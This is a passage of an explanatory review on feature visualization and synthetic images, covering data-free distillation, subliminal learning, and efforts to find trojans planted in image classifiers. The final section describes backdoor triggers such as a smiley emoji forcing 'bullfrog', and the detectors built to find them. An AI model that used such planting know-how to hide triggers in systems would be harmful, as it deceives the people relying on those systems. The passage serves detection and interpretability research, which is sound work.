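The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But six outside classifiers mostly recognized the method's pictures in one study, while in the other the network used to generate the pictures mostly did not, so the method must be very sensitive to the details.

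People also identified VITAL's pictures most accurately. In one study, 58 participants wrote a word or short description for each picture, and a language program measured how similar each answer was to the true class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

But VITAL matches its class pictures to photographs of the class, so CLIP may be recognizing something that ResNet-50 never learned. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. If a unit detects birds' beaks, for instance, grass in the background should have little influence on the picture, even when most of the bird photographs contain grass.

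The low scores in the table are cleaner evidence. The 2017 method uses no photographs of the class being pictured, and the researchers found its pictures from ResNet-50 repetitive and hard to interpret. CLIP still recognized 6.7 percent of them, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

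## Training a new network on a network's synthetic images

The classifiers that recognized synthetic pictures in the last section had already learned about objects from their own training data. A harder test is to train a new network on synthetic images alone and measure its accuracy on real photographs. Software can run the whole test without anyone looking at an image.

Most of this research has the practical aim of training a new network without the original training images. For example, a hospital may be allowed to share a trained network but not the patients' scans it was trained on, which leaves an engineer who wants to train a smaller version with no images to use. The engineer can instead compute images from the network itself. Some of these images are closely related to feature visualizations, while others have little in common with them.

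### Teachers, students and soft labels

In distillation, a program trains a student network to imitate its teacher by running the same image through both and adjusting the student's weights to bring its class probabilities closer to the teacher's. It usually measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and qₖ is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two lists agree. Nobody has to label the images, because the teacher's output serves as the label.

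A teacher's full list of probabilities is a soft label, and a single class name is a hard label. If a teacher with three classes gives an image raw scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 95.0, 4.7 and 0.2 percent. The hard label is "cat", while the soft label also records that the image looks more like a dog than like a truck. Many methods make such differences easier to learn from by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent.

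Soft labels carry knowledge directly from the teacher, so a student that does well may have learned from the labels, the images or both. Hard labels give a cleaner test of the images, because the researchers choose the class name before they compute the image.

### The same images with and without the teacher

The images from Dream Distillation taught a student 88.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the teacher's outputs and 44 percent without them. As described earlier, Bhardwaj and colleagues made these images by matching targets based on clusters of real activations. The activations came from the teacher's last layer before the class scores, averaged over all positions in the picture. For each cluster, the researchers kept the center c and about 50 directions pⱼ along which the activations varied most. Each synthetic image then got its own target,

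t = c + Σ εⱼ pⱼ

where each εⱼ is a random number that varies as much as the real activations do in that direction. A program adjusted the pixels for 500 steps to bring the image's activations in that layer as close as possible to t. The researchers made 50,000 images this way.

These images are similar to feature visualizations but are made differently. Activation maximization makes a single unit's activation as high as possible, whereas this program pushed a whole layer's activations toward a moderate pattern that real photographs produce. Its formula also has no penalty to make the images smooth or recognizable.

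The student in the comparison had the same design as the teacher, which scored 95 percent. A student with 100,000 weights instead of 8.9 million reached about 80 percent on the synthetic images with the teacher's help and 91 percent on real photographs. The 44 percent result shows that the images and their class names contain information a new network can use, but it may understate how much.

A similar experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests why. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they optimized an image until its activations in the last layer before the class scores matched the photograph's, and gave it the photograph's class as a hard label. A new network trained on these images classified 45.6 percent of real photographs correctly when the optimization started from noise, almost the same as in Dream Distillation, and 87.7 percent when it started from randomly chosen photographs. The starting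 photographs could not have supplied the right classes, because they had no connection with the labels. To a person, each finished image still looked mostly like its starting photograph, so the label would usually have seemed wrong.

The useful information in the second set must therefore have come from the optimization. The researchers suggest that the student did worse on the first set because images built from noise are too different from photographs. If so, Dream Distillation's images may also be too different from photographs, and a student trained differently might learn more from them.

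They repeated the experiment with a source network they had trained to resist adversarial examples. A new network trained on images built from noise, with hard labels alone, then reached 84.1 percent accuracy. But these images resembled the photographs whose activations they were built to match, so the process came close to copying each photograph through the network, whereas feature visualizations are made without a photograph to copy.

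The relabeled photographs described earlier are closer to feature visualizations in one respect, because the optimization targeted a single class output. However, it could change each photograph only slightly. New networks trained on such photographs were more accurate on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, than on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet groups, they reached 87.9 percent accuracy with randomly chosen labels and 64.4 percent with labels that followed a fixed wrong rule.

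Some images optimized against one network are of little use for training another. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that fool the source network but not other networks, and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabeled photographs from a ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from these images were the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Testing whether other networks recognize a synthetic image is therefore a reasonable but rough way to judge whether the image contains more than the quirks of its source network.

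### From noise to DeepInversion

DeepInversion adds constraints to ordinary activation maximization one at a time, which makes it possible to see how each affects the student. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, start from noise and search for the image x that minimizes

L(x, y) + R(x)

The first term, L, is small when the teacher gives the chosen class y a high probability. Without R, the method is activation maximization of a class probability, with no prior.

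R has up to three parts. The first penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighboring pixels. Using this part alone produces an image close to an ordinary feature visualization of a class output. Yin and colleagues call this method DeepDream, although the original DeepDream usually started from a photograph.

The second part uses batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales each channel's activations during training. To do this, the network keeps a running record of each channel's mean and variance over the training photographs. DeepInversion penalizes synthetic images whose activations depart from that record:

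R_feature = Σ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σ ‖σₗ²(x) − vₗ‖

Here mₗ and vₗ are the stored means and variances for layer l, μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the same quantities for a batch of synthetic images, and both sums run over the layers.

The third part rewards images on which the teacher and the student disagree, which steers the search toward images that the teacher classifies confidently and the student still gets wrong. Yin and colleagues call this version Adaptive DeepInversion. They added a new batch of images after every 50 steps of student training.

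The table shows the students' accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, in percent. All the students started from random weights and learned from the teacher's soft labels. VGG-11 is an older network design.

| Terms in the formula | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability only | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Smoothness and pixel size added | 36.6 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
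| Batch-normalization statistics added | 84.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| Student disagreement added | 90.8 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| The teacher itself | 92.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |

The student networks learned little from the images closest to feature visualizations, even though the teacher labeled every one. Using the stored statistics produced the largest improvement. These statistics can keep the images within the range where the teacher's outputs are informative and where what the student learns applies to photographs, but they are averages over all ten classes, so they can't by themselves distinguish a horse from a truck.

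DeepInversion uses statistics already stored in the network, so it needs no photographs to make its images. This is an advantage over Dream Distillation, which needed activations from real images. The statistics constrain each batch as a whole, so one image can be atypical if the others compensate. A DeepInversion image is therefore more like one item in a sample of imitation training data than a picture of a unit.

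Human judgment also had a smaller role than in some earlier work on feature visualization. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings for their generator method by how good the images looked, while Yin and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest student accuracy. That search presumably required real labeled photographs, but the images didn't have to be recognizable to people.

### Recognition by other classifiers

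Yin and colleagues also generated ImageNet-sized images from a ResNet-50 and ran them through four other classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage that each network put in the intended class.

| Images | ResNet-50 (the source) | VGG-11 | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-V3 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream-style | 100 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 80.1 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 94.4 |

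ResNet-50 classified both sets perfectly, so its output could not be used to tell that other networks would fail to recognize most of the DeepDream-style images. The class information in the DeepInversion images must have come from ResNet-50, since the stored statistics are the same for every class. The other networks could use this information to classify the images without ResNet-50.

The ImageNet classifiers had all learned from the same labeled photographs, though. In the study by Görgün and colleagues, CLIP, which was not trained on those photographs, recognized fewer than a third of the DeepInversion images. Some of what the classifiers recognize may therefore be specific to networks trained on ImageNet.

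### Images that maximize one class

The weak results for DeepDream-style images might mean that maximizing a single class output is a poor way to make training images. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (2019) by comparing two kinds of target. They optimized some images from noise until the teacher gave nearly all its probability to one class, and others until its output matched a chosen mixture, such as mostly cat with some dog.

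They took plausible mixtures from the teacher's last layer, which has a list of weights wₖ for each class. Two classes count as similar if their weights point in similar directions:

similarity of i and j = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The program rescaled these similarities and used them to set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Mixtures drawn from it combined cats with dogs more often than with airplanes.

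A student trained on 40,000 mixed-target images from a CIFAR-10 teacher reached 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 80.1 percent when it learned from the teacher on real photographs. Students learned far less from single-class images on all three datasets tested, and making more of these images helped relatively little. This is probably because single-class images are examples the teacher classifies with the most confidence, while a student also needs examples near the boundaries between classes. Ordinary feature visualizations of class outputs have the same limitation.

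But single-class images can work well if the teacher labels many altered versions of them. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, start from a smooth color gradient and raise the probability of one class until it reaches 99.9 percent or the program runs out of steps. This is activation maximization of a class output in nearly its plainest form. They assume that they can see only the teacher's outputs and not its weights, so they estimate the gradient by adding small random patterns uᵢ to the image and measuring how the outcome changes:

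gradient ≈ (1/8) Σ [J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x)] uᵢ / σ

J is the logarithm of the class probability, σ is the size of the change, and the sum covers eight patterns. On CIFAR-10, each pattern begins as a 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 grid, which the program enlarges to fill the image. This makes the steps smooth, and the smoothness probably acts as a prior even though the formula has no penalty.

A ResNet-18 student trained on 40,000 synthetic images from a ResNet-34 teacher reached 88.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 91.3 percent with 200,000 images. The teacher's accuracy was about 95 percent. In a setup close to that of Nayak and colleagues, the method reached 78.4 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for mixed targets.

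The training procedure probably explains much of this success. Each time the program used an image, it applied four random alterations from a list of seventeen, such as rotation, blur or inverted colors, and ran the altered version through the teacher again. Over 200 passes, the 40,000 images produced 8 million new teacher outputs. Nayak and colleagues used no such alterations when they compared the two kinds of target. Mukherjee and colleagues' student learned how the teacher responds in a wide region around each image, including where the teacher's outputs are less certain. The images were useful to a machine largely as starting points for collecting more of the teacher's outputs.

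### How much the teacher's outputs explain

If a student network learns mostly from the teacher's soft labels, it should also learn from images unrelated to the teacher. Yin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. The teacher was a version of ResNet-50 with 77.3 percent accuracy, and the student had the same design but started from random weights. The table gives the student's accuracy after 90 passes through each set of images.

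| Images | Number | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1 |
| Photographs from MS COCO, a different collection | 127,000 | 72.3 |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 68.0 |
| Images from BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs | 215,000 | 64.0 |

After 250 passes, and with a technique that blends pairs of images, the DeepInversion student reached 73.8 percent accuracy, only 3.5 points below its teacher. That is impressive for a network trained without photographs. But with the same number of passes, a student trained on MS COCO photographs, which were made without the teacher, did better than one trained on DeepInversion images. Bhardwaj and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale: their small student did about as well with photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes, as with synthetic images.

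Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, examined soft labels in dataset distillation, a related field that tries to replace a large dataset with a few images per class. They compared synthetic images from existing methods with real training photographs picked at random and labeled by a trained network. Only one of the existing methods they tested works on full-sized ImageNet images, and it matches batch-normalization statistics, as DeepInversion does. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each set.

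| Images per class | Random photographs, hard labels | Random photographs, soft labels | Synthetic images, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 20.4 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 28.2 | 53.4 | 52.8 |
| 200 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 57.0 |

Random photographs with soft labels worked about as well as the synthetic images or better, and they worked far better than the same number of random photographs with hard labels. The synthetic method even had an advantage in labels, because it stores 300 soft labels per image, each for a different alteration of that image.

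In some cases with small datasets, synthetic images did train networks better than photographs. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, networks reached 53.2 percent accuracy with the best synthetic method and 21.1 percent with random photographs. With 50 per class, the figures were 75.3 and 62.1 percent. But that method optimizes images for how well a network performs after training on them, rather than to activate any unit, so its success is not evidence about feature visualizations.

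In another experiment, on Tiny-ImageNet, Qin and colleagues removed every photograph of one class but left that class's probabilities in the soft labels of the other photographs. The student still recognized the missing class nearly as well as before, because it had learned from the labels which other images resembled the class. When they instead kept the photographs of the class but deleted its probabilities from all the other labels, accuracy on that class fell sharply, reaching zero with one image per class.

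A high score from a student trained on soft labels is therefore weak evidence about what the synthetic images contain, though this doesn't prove that they contain no information, since real photographs contain plenty. The hard-label results of Bhardwaj and colleagues and of Ilyas and colleagues are much better evidence, although the scores are lower.

### Learning about digits from random noise

A student can even learn from images that contain no knowledge. The experiment showing this comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study of how students pick up unintended traits from their teachers. Kitkana and Arora repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their small handwritten-digit classifier had thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher on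 real digits using only the ten digit outputs.

The student began with the same random weights that the teacher had before training. It learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 percent, against 10 percent for guessing, although it had seen no digits, digit labels or images computed from the teacher. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

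The shared starting weights make this possible. Let d be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the three meaningless outputs respond to small weight changes. The teacher's three outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

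dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. So matching the teacher on any image moves the student at least slightly in the direction that the teacher moved when it learned about digits, unless the three outputs didn't change at all. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because d then no longer describes the difference between the two networks.

The argument covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora found that throughout training, the student's steps overlapped with steps that would improve digit classification about 78 percent of the time. The overlap was tiny on average, but when they removed it from each step, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, even though it matched the three outputs just as well as before. A separate test in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows that the student has to be able to change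 the weights connecting its neurons. When it could change only the constants added to each neuron's sum, accuracy stayed near chance.

The students in the DeepInversion tables started from random weights, so this effect is unlikely to explain their success, but it could matter when a student starts with some of the teacher's weights. In a coursework project, *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Tripurwar, Maurya and Dishant (2025) deleted three quarters of a ResNet-18's weights, which reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.3 to 73.3 percent. They then trained the damaged network on 1,024 DeepInversion images, with the original as teacher, and its accuracy rose to 93.1 percent. The damaged network had kept the teacher's largest weights, so the images didn't have to supply most of the knowledge. Repeating the training with random noise in place of the images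 would show how much they did supply.

Yin and colleagues trained a copy of an ImageNet classifier to recognize 200 new bird classes without forgetting the old ones. They mixed the new bird photographs with 250 synthetic images of each old class. The network kept 65.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet with DeepInversion images and 56.0 percent with DeepDream-style images, compared with 68.1 percent with real photographs of the old classes. New student networks trained on DeepDream-style images reached only 30 to 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such images may work better here because the network has already learned the old classes and only has to retain them.

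### Recent methods and outside knowledge

Many newer methods train a generator to produce the images instead of optimizing each one separately. In *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a generator from scratch using the teacher and no real photographs. The generator is trained to produce images that the teacher classifies confidently and that match the teacher's batch-normalization statistics, as in DeepInversion. The researchers also alter how strongly the generator uses coarse and fine detail, because earlier generators relied on a narrow range of detail and produced repetitive images.

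With a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained on a generator's images reached 95.5 percent accuracy, compared with 95.2 percent for a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs. Partway through training, the generator's birds and frogs were fairly clear, but its images of classes that the teacher found harder looked like abstract noise. The student trained on all of them. These images are further from feature visualizations than DeepInversion's are, because the generator learns to produce whole sets of useful examples.

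Progress on ImageNet is less clear. Lyu and colleagues report 69.3 percent for their method and 68.0 percent for DeepInversion, but Yin and colleagues had already reached 73.8 percent with longer training. Yin and colleagues used a slightly better teacher, which may account for some of the difference.

Other recent methods use a generator already trained on photographs. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written descriptions, and a language model that writes varied descriptions for each class. During generation, the method steers each image toward what the teacher treats as familiar and toward the teacher's stored statistics. A ResNet-18 student trained on 140,000 of these images reached 65.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 69.7 percent of the same network trained on real photographs. In the same study, three methods without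 a pretrained generator reached 37 to 40 percent.

That gap may partly reflect how the researchers ran the older methods. One of them, NAYER, scores 38.6 percent in the study by He and colleagues but 68.9 percent on the same dataset in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The second study used larger networks, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

PRISM's images also depend heavily on knowledge that the teacher never had. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, a student trained on Stable Diffusion images made from varied descriptions reached 82.9 percent accuracy without steering by the teacher and 83.5 percent with it. The teacher still labeled the images during student training, but it contributed little to what they showed.

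An earlier method that also used a text-based generator had this problem with ImageNet's class for the papillon, a small spaniel whose name is French for "butterfly". Given only the class name, the generator produced butterflies. The teacher had learned the class from photographs of dogs, so the butterflies can only have come from the generator.

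## Finding faults planted in image classifiers

When Olah and colleagues concluded that a GoogLeNet channel detects dog fur, they had no known correct answer to check this against. Researchers can create one by planting a fault in a network. A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Researchers who planted the trojan know its trigger, so they can tell whether someone studying the network has found it.

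A trojan also tests whether a method can find a fault that ordinary testing misses. If no test photograph contains the trigger, the classifier's accuracy on them looks normal, and natural examples taken from them can't show the trigger. A synthetic image might show it, because the optimization isn't limited to what those photographs contain.

### Twelve known triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained it a little further on data that included a small share of altered or mislabeled photographs, which reduced its accuracy on normal photographs by 2.9 percentage points. They chose triggers that most people would recognize:

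- Four patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted onto a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- Four style trojans respond when software redraws the whole photograph in a texture such as jellybeans or wood grain.
- Four natural-feature trojans respond to an ordinary object in the scene. A fork makes the classifier answer "cicada".

The natural-feature triggers worked only 31 to 43 percent of the time, while each of the others worked at least 82 percent of the time.

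The researchers then tested nine methods of synthesizing images. For each trojan, a method produced 100 images, and a program kept the ten that scored best on the method's objective. A separate group of 100 people for each method saw the ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

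Four of the methods were forms of feature visualization. Two visualized the output for the trojan's target class, the wrong answer the trojan produces. The other two visualized ten neurons in the last layer before the class scores. A program chose these neurons by doubling each one's activation and measuring how much the target class's score rose. In each pair, one method used the Fourier parameterization from the 2017 recipe and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position and so favors smooth, clear shapes.

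The other methods start from the adversarial patch, a small square optimized so that pasting it onto unrelated photographs makes the classifier give the target answer. TABOR adds penalties on the patch's size. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen make their patches with an image generator, which acts as a prior. SNAFUE uses generator-made patches to search for real images with a similar effect.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who picked the right trigger, averaged over the trojans of each type.

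| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
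| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method reached 47 percent. The combination of all nine reached 49 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The results of feature visualization depended heavily on the prior. People did no better than guessing with the Fourier parameterization, but scored 37 percent with a CPPN and the same class outputs. The classifier contained the same trojans in both cases, so the Fourier images missed information that could be recovered from those outputs. Their failure fits the finding by Fel and colleagues that the 2017 recipe works badly on deeper networks. Software problems also contributed, since the optimizer sometimes failed on individual neurons and left a blank gray image.

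Results also varied widely between trojans, which the averages don't show. With CPPN images of class outputs, 97 percent of people identified the smiley emoji and 83 percent the fork, but only 1 percent identified the strawberry and nobody identified the wood grain. Random guessing would have been right about 12 percent of the time, so the strawberry and wood grain images must have steered people toward a wrong option. One likely reason is that the strawberry's target class is "goose", and an image optimized for that output can raise its score by showing a goose. A patch has to change the classifier's answer while covering only part of an unrelated photograph, which is closer to what a trigger does. That may be why the patches made with a generator did better overall.

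Images of individual neurons were less useful than images of the class output. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognizes a trigger through a combination of neurons, and because many of the neurons they visualized had little to do with the trigger.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate success. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45 percent of people picked the right answer for the jellybean trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options. They also warn that trojans tend to be strong associations, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

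Even so, synthetic images were useful for a task that many other tools fail at. The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the classifier's answer. Although the test photographs already contained a patch trigger, most of the methods struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector did.

### Programs in place of the respondents

Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to CLIP, the network trained on pictures and text. For each question, CLIP compared the synthetic images with the eight options and gave each option a probability. Its average probability for the right answer ranged from 6 to 21 percent, depending on the method. People clearly did better, although these probabilities are not directly comparable with the share of people who chose correctly. For the fork, 98 percent of people chose correctly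 using RFLA-Perturb's images, while CLIP gave the right answer a probability of at most 5 percent with any method.

CLIP dates from 2021, and programs that interpret images have improved greatly since then, so its failure is weak evidence about what a current program could do with the same images.

SNAFUE uses the classifier itself, rather than a person, to interpret the synthetic patches. It runs the patches through the classifier, records the activations in the last layer before the class scores, and looks for real images that produce similar activations. It then pastes the most similar images onto photographs and keeps those that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target class. A person is needed only at the end, to describe what the remaining images have in common.

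This search can replace a good deal of human interpretation. Earlier researchers had relied on people to interpret what they saw and try out ideas, and had found nine cases in which pasting a picture of one thing onto a photograph of another made an ImageNet classifier give the wrong answer. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues report that SNAFUE found, without human help, real images that caused the error in all nine cases. In most cases, the images had features similar to those the earlier researchers had identified.

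Here a program successfully uses the synthetic patch as a search query. But the program compares activations, so it might do as well with a target computed directly in the last layer, without making an image. The search is also limited to the images in its collection, and it can miss a trigger that is among them. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, only two appeared among SNAFUE's ten best images for their trojans.

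The researchers also tried to automate the final interpretation, but a person was clearly better at it. BLIP captioned each of ten images that SNAFUE had found, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, summarized what the captions had in common. The method worked for sets of images showing cats or young children. For black-and-white birds and red cars, the summaries named the objects but missed some of the qualities that mattered. For a set of images with parallel stripes, ChatGPT found no common theme.

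### The four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. A competition to find these triggers ended in March 2024. The rules, published on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, let entrants find them "by any means necessary". Entrants had one guess for each trojan and had to submit their code with a short explanation of how they reached the guess. Unlike the survey, the competition gave no options to choose from, so a lucky guess was much less likely.

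*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists every guess in a table. The column headings give the trigger and, in brackets, the wrong answer it produces.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
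| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

For some of the wrong guesses, SNAFUE had probably found features of the target class instead of the trigger, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. Its developers had described this failure in 2023. "Christmas tree" was closer to the truth, because a potted plant and a Christmas tree can look alike.

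Prototype Generation was the entry closest to ordinary feature visualization. Tagade and Rumbelow changed their method for the competition because maximizing the class score tended to bring out the features the network had learned from normal photographs and hide the trojan. They replaced the class score with a measure of how well the direction of the activations matched a target, and rewarded differences among the images, but the normal features were still prominent.

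In a second challenge, entrants had to help crowdworkers identify the 12 original triggers. Prototype Generation came last of the four entries, although its developers had used it to find three secret triggers. Their familiarity with the method and unlimited time to study the images may have helped. The secret trojans were also all of the natural-feature type, which is easier to identify than the style type with most methods.

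RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to produce patches that the classifier assigns to the target class, with a penalty for patches that look like that class. A trojan can make a classifier confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger, so the team also compared the classifier with a clean one to find these new confusions. The program then checked whether the classifier put a generated patch in one of the newly confused classes, which helped it choose patches without relying on someone's impression of them. RFLA-Gen2 also won the crowdworker challenge, with a score above the previous record of 49 percent.

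### Putting the trigger into words

FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion) first optimizes a synthetic image patch that produces the target answer without resembling the target class. A vision-language model then captions the patch, and a diffusion model redraws the patch using the caption as a guide.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists FEUD's captions for the 12 original trojans. Four captions name the trigger (the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donut). Two more come close, describing the smiley emoji as "a yellow object with a face in it" and the sandwich as a hamburger. In these six cases, software named or nearly named the trigger before anyone looked at an image.

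The other six captions failed to identify the trigger, although the one for the strawberry did mention a piece of fruit. The caption for the wood-grain trigger described birds on a branch, and the one for the apple described a blue and green object in someone's hands. Crowdworkers who saw the redrawn images averaged 78 percent correct on the six trojans with good captions and 12 percent, no better than guessing, on the rest. They had little chance to make up for the program's failures, because the diffusion model had used the faulty captions to redraw the patches.

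The captioning program replaced a human viewer at one step, but people still scored the result in the survey, and someone still had to settle on a guess for the secret trojans. FEUD also used a great deal of knowledge that wasn't in the classifier. The captioning model could recognize and name forks, and the diffusion model could draw one.

TextCAVs reached the same kind of answer without making an image. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain how it works. CLIP turns a word into a list of numbers, and a program learns to convert such lists into activations in the last layer before the classifier's scores. The classifier's sensitivity to word c for class k is then

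S = wₖ · h(c)

where h(c) is the converted list for the word and wₖ is the class's list of weights in the final layer. A large S means that adding the concept to the activations would raise the score for that class. Learning the conversion takes photographs, but after that the program needs only words and the classifier's weights.

A high score alone doesn't reveal a trojan, because concepts that normally belong to the class also score highly. Suppose the last layer has three features, and the weights for "drum" are (2, 1, 0) in a clean network and (2, 1, 1.5) in the trojaned one. Let "drumstick" convert to (1, 0.5, 0) and "carrot" to (0, 0.2, 1).

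| Word | Clean network | Trojaned network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumstick | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

In the trojaned network, "drumstick" still scores higher than "carrot", but the difference between the networks' scores is larger for "carrot". In the competition, a language model supplied words related to each ImageNet class, and the program listed the five words with the largest difference for each target class.

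Without a clean network, an expert on the subject can instead remove the words that belong with the class and try out new ones. Nicolson and colleagues think an expert should ideally filter the list. The automatic version replaces the expert's judgment with a comparison between two networks, but someone still has to pick one word from the top five.

They also tested the method on a fault more like one that could arise by accident. They trained a chest X-ray classifier on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a tube, pacemaker or other support device. They then ranked sentences from clinical reports by how strongly the classifier associated them with a collapsed lung. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the ordinary data. The researchers labeled the sentences themselves, but the problem was already visible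 in the ranking, without a picture.

The success of TextCAVs shows that one can find a trigger from the weights without a feature visualization, but not that words are better in general. TextCAVs can find only triggers that are on its word list, while an optimized image could in principle show a trigger that nobody had thought to list. The four secret triggers were all common objects with simple names. On the 12 original trojans, which included styles, TextCAVs came third, behind RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD.

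The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, while no such comparison appears in the descriptions of the other three. The top two entries' advantage may have come from that extra information as much as from how they presented the results.

### Detectors that give a verdict

In all these tests, someone already knew that the network contained a trojan and wanted to find its trigger. TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that started in 2019, initially tested whether software could detect if a given network contained a trojan at all. Research teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each network was trojaned. The organizers ran it on networks the teams had never seen, and no person looked at an image during the test.

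The program's final report (Reese et al.) describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger by optimizing an input until it changes the network's answer. For image classifiers, this closely resembles activation maximization. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the network on any input. One simple version checks whether the final-layer weights for one class have an unusually large sum, since a class that the network assigns to any photograph containing the trigger tends to accumulate positive weights.

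The organizers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best reported result for each approach in three rounds. Object detectors are networks that locate and name the objects in a picture.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
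|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Neither approach won every time. The February 2023 round used more varied data and network designs than the August 2022 round, which probably made it harder to learn what normal weights look like. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks with reference networks for comparison. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as networks grew. But it takes far more computation and works poorly when the trigger is large or varies from one input to the next.

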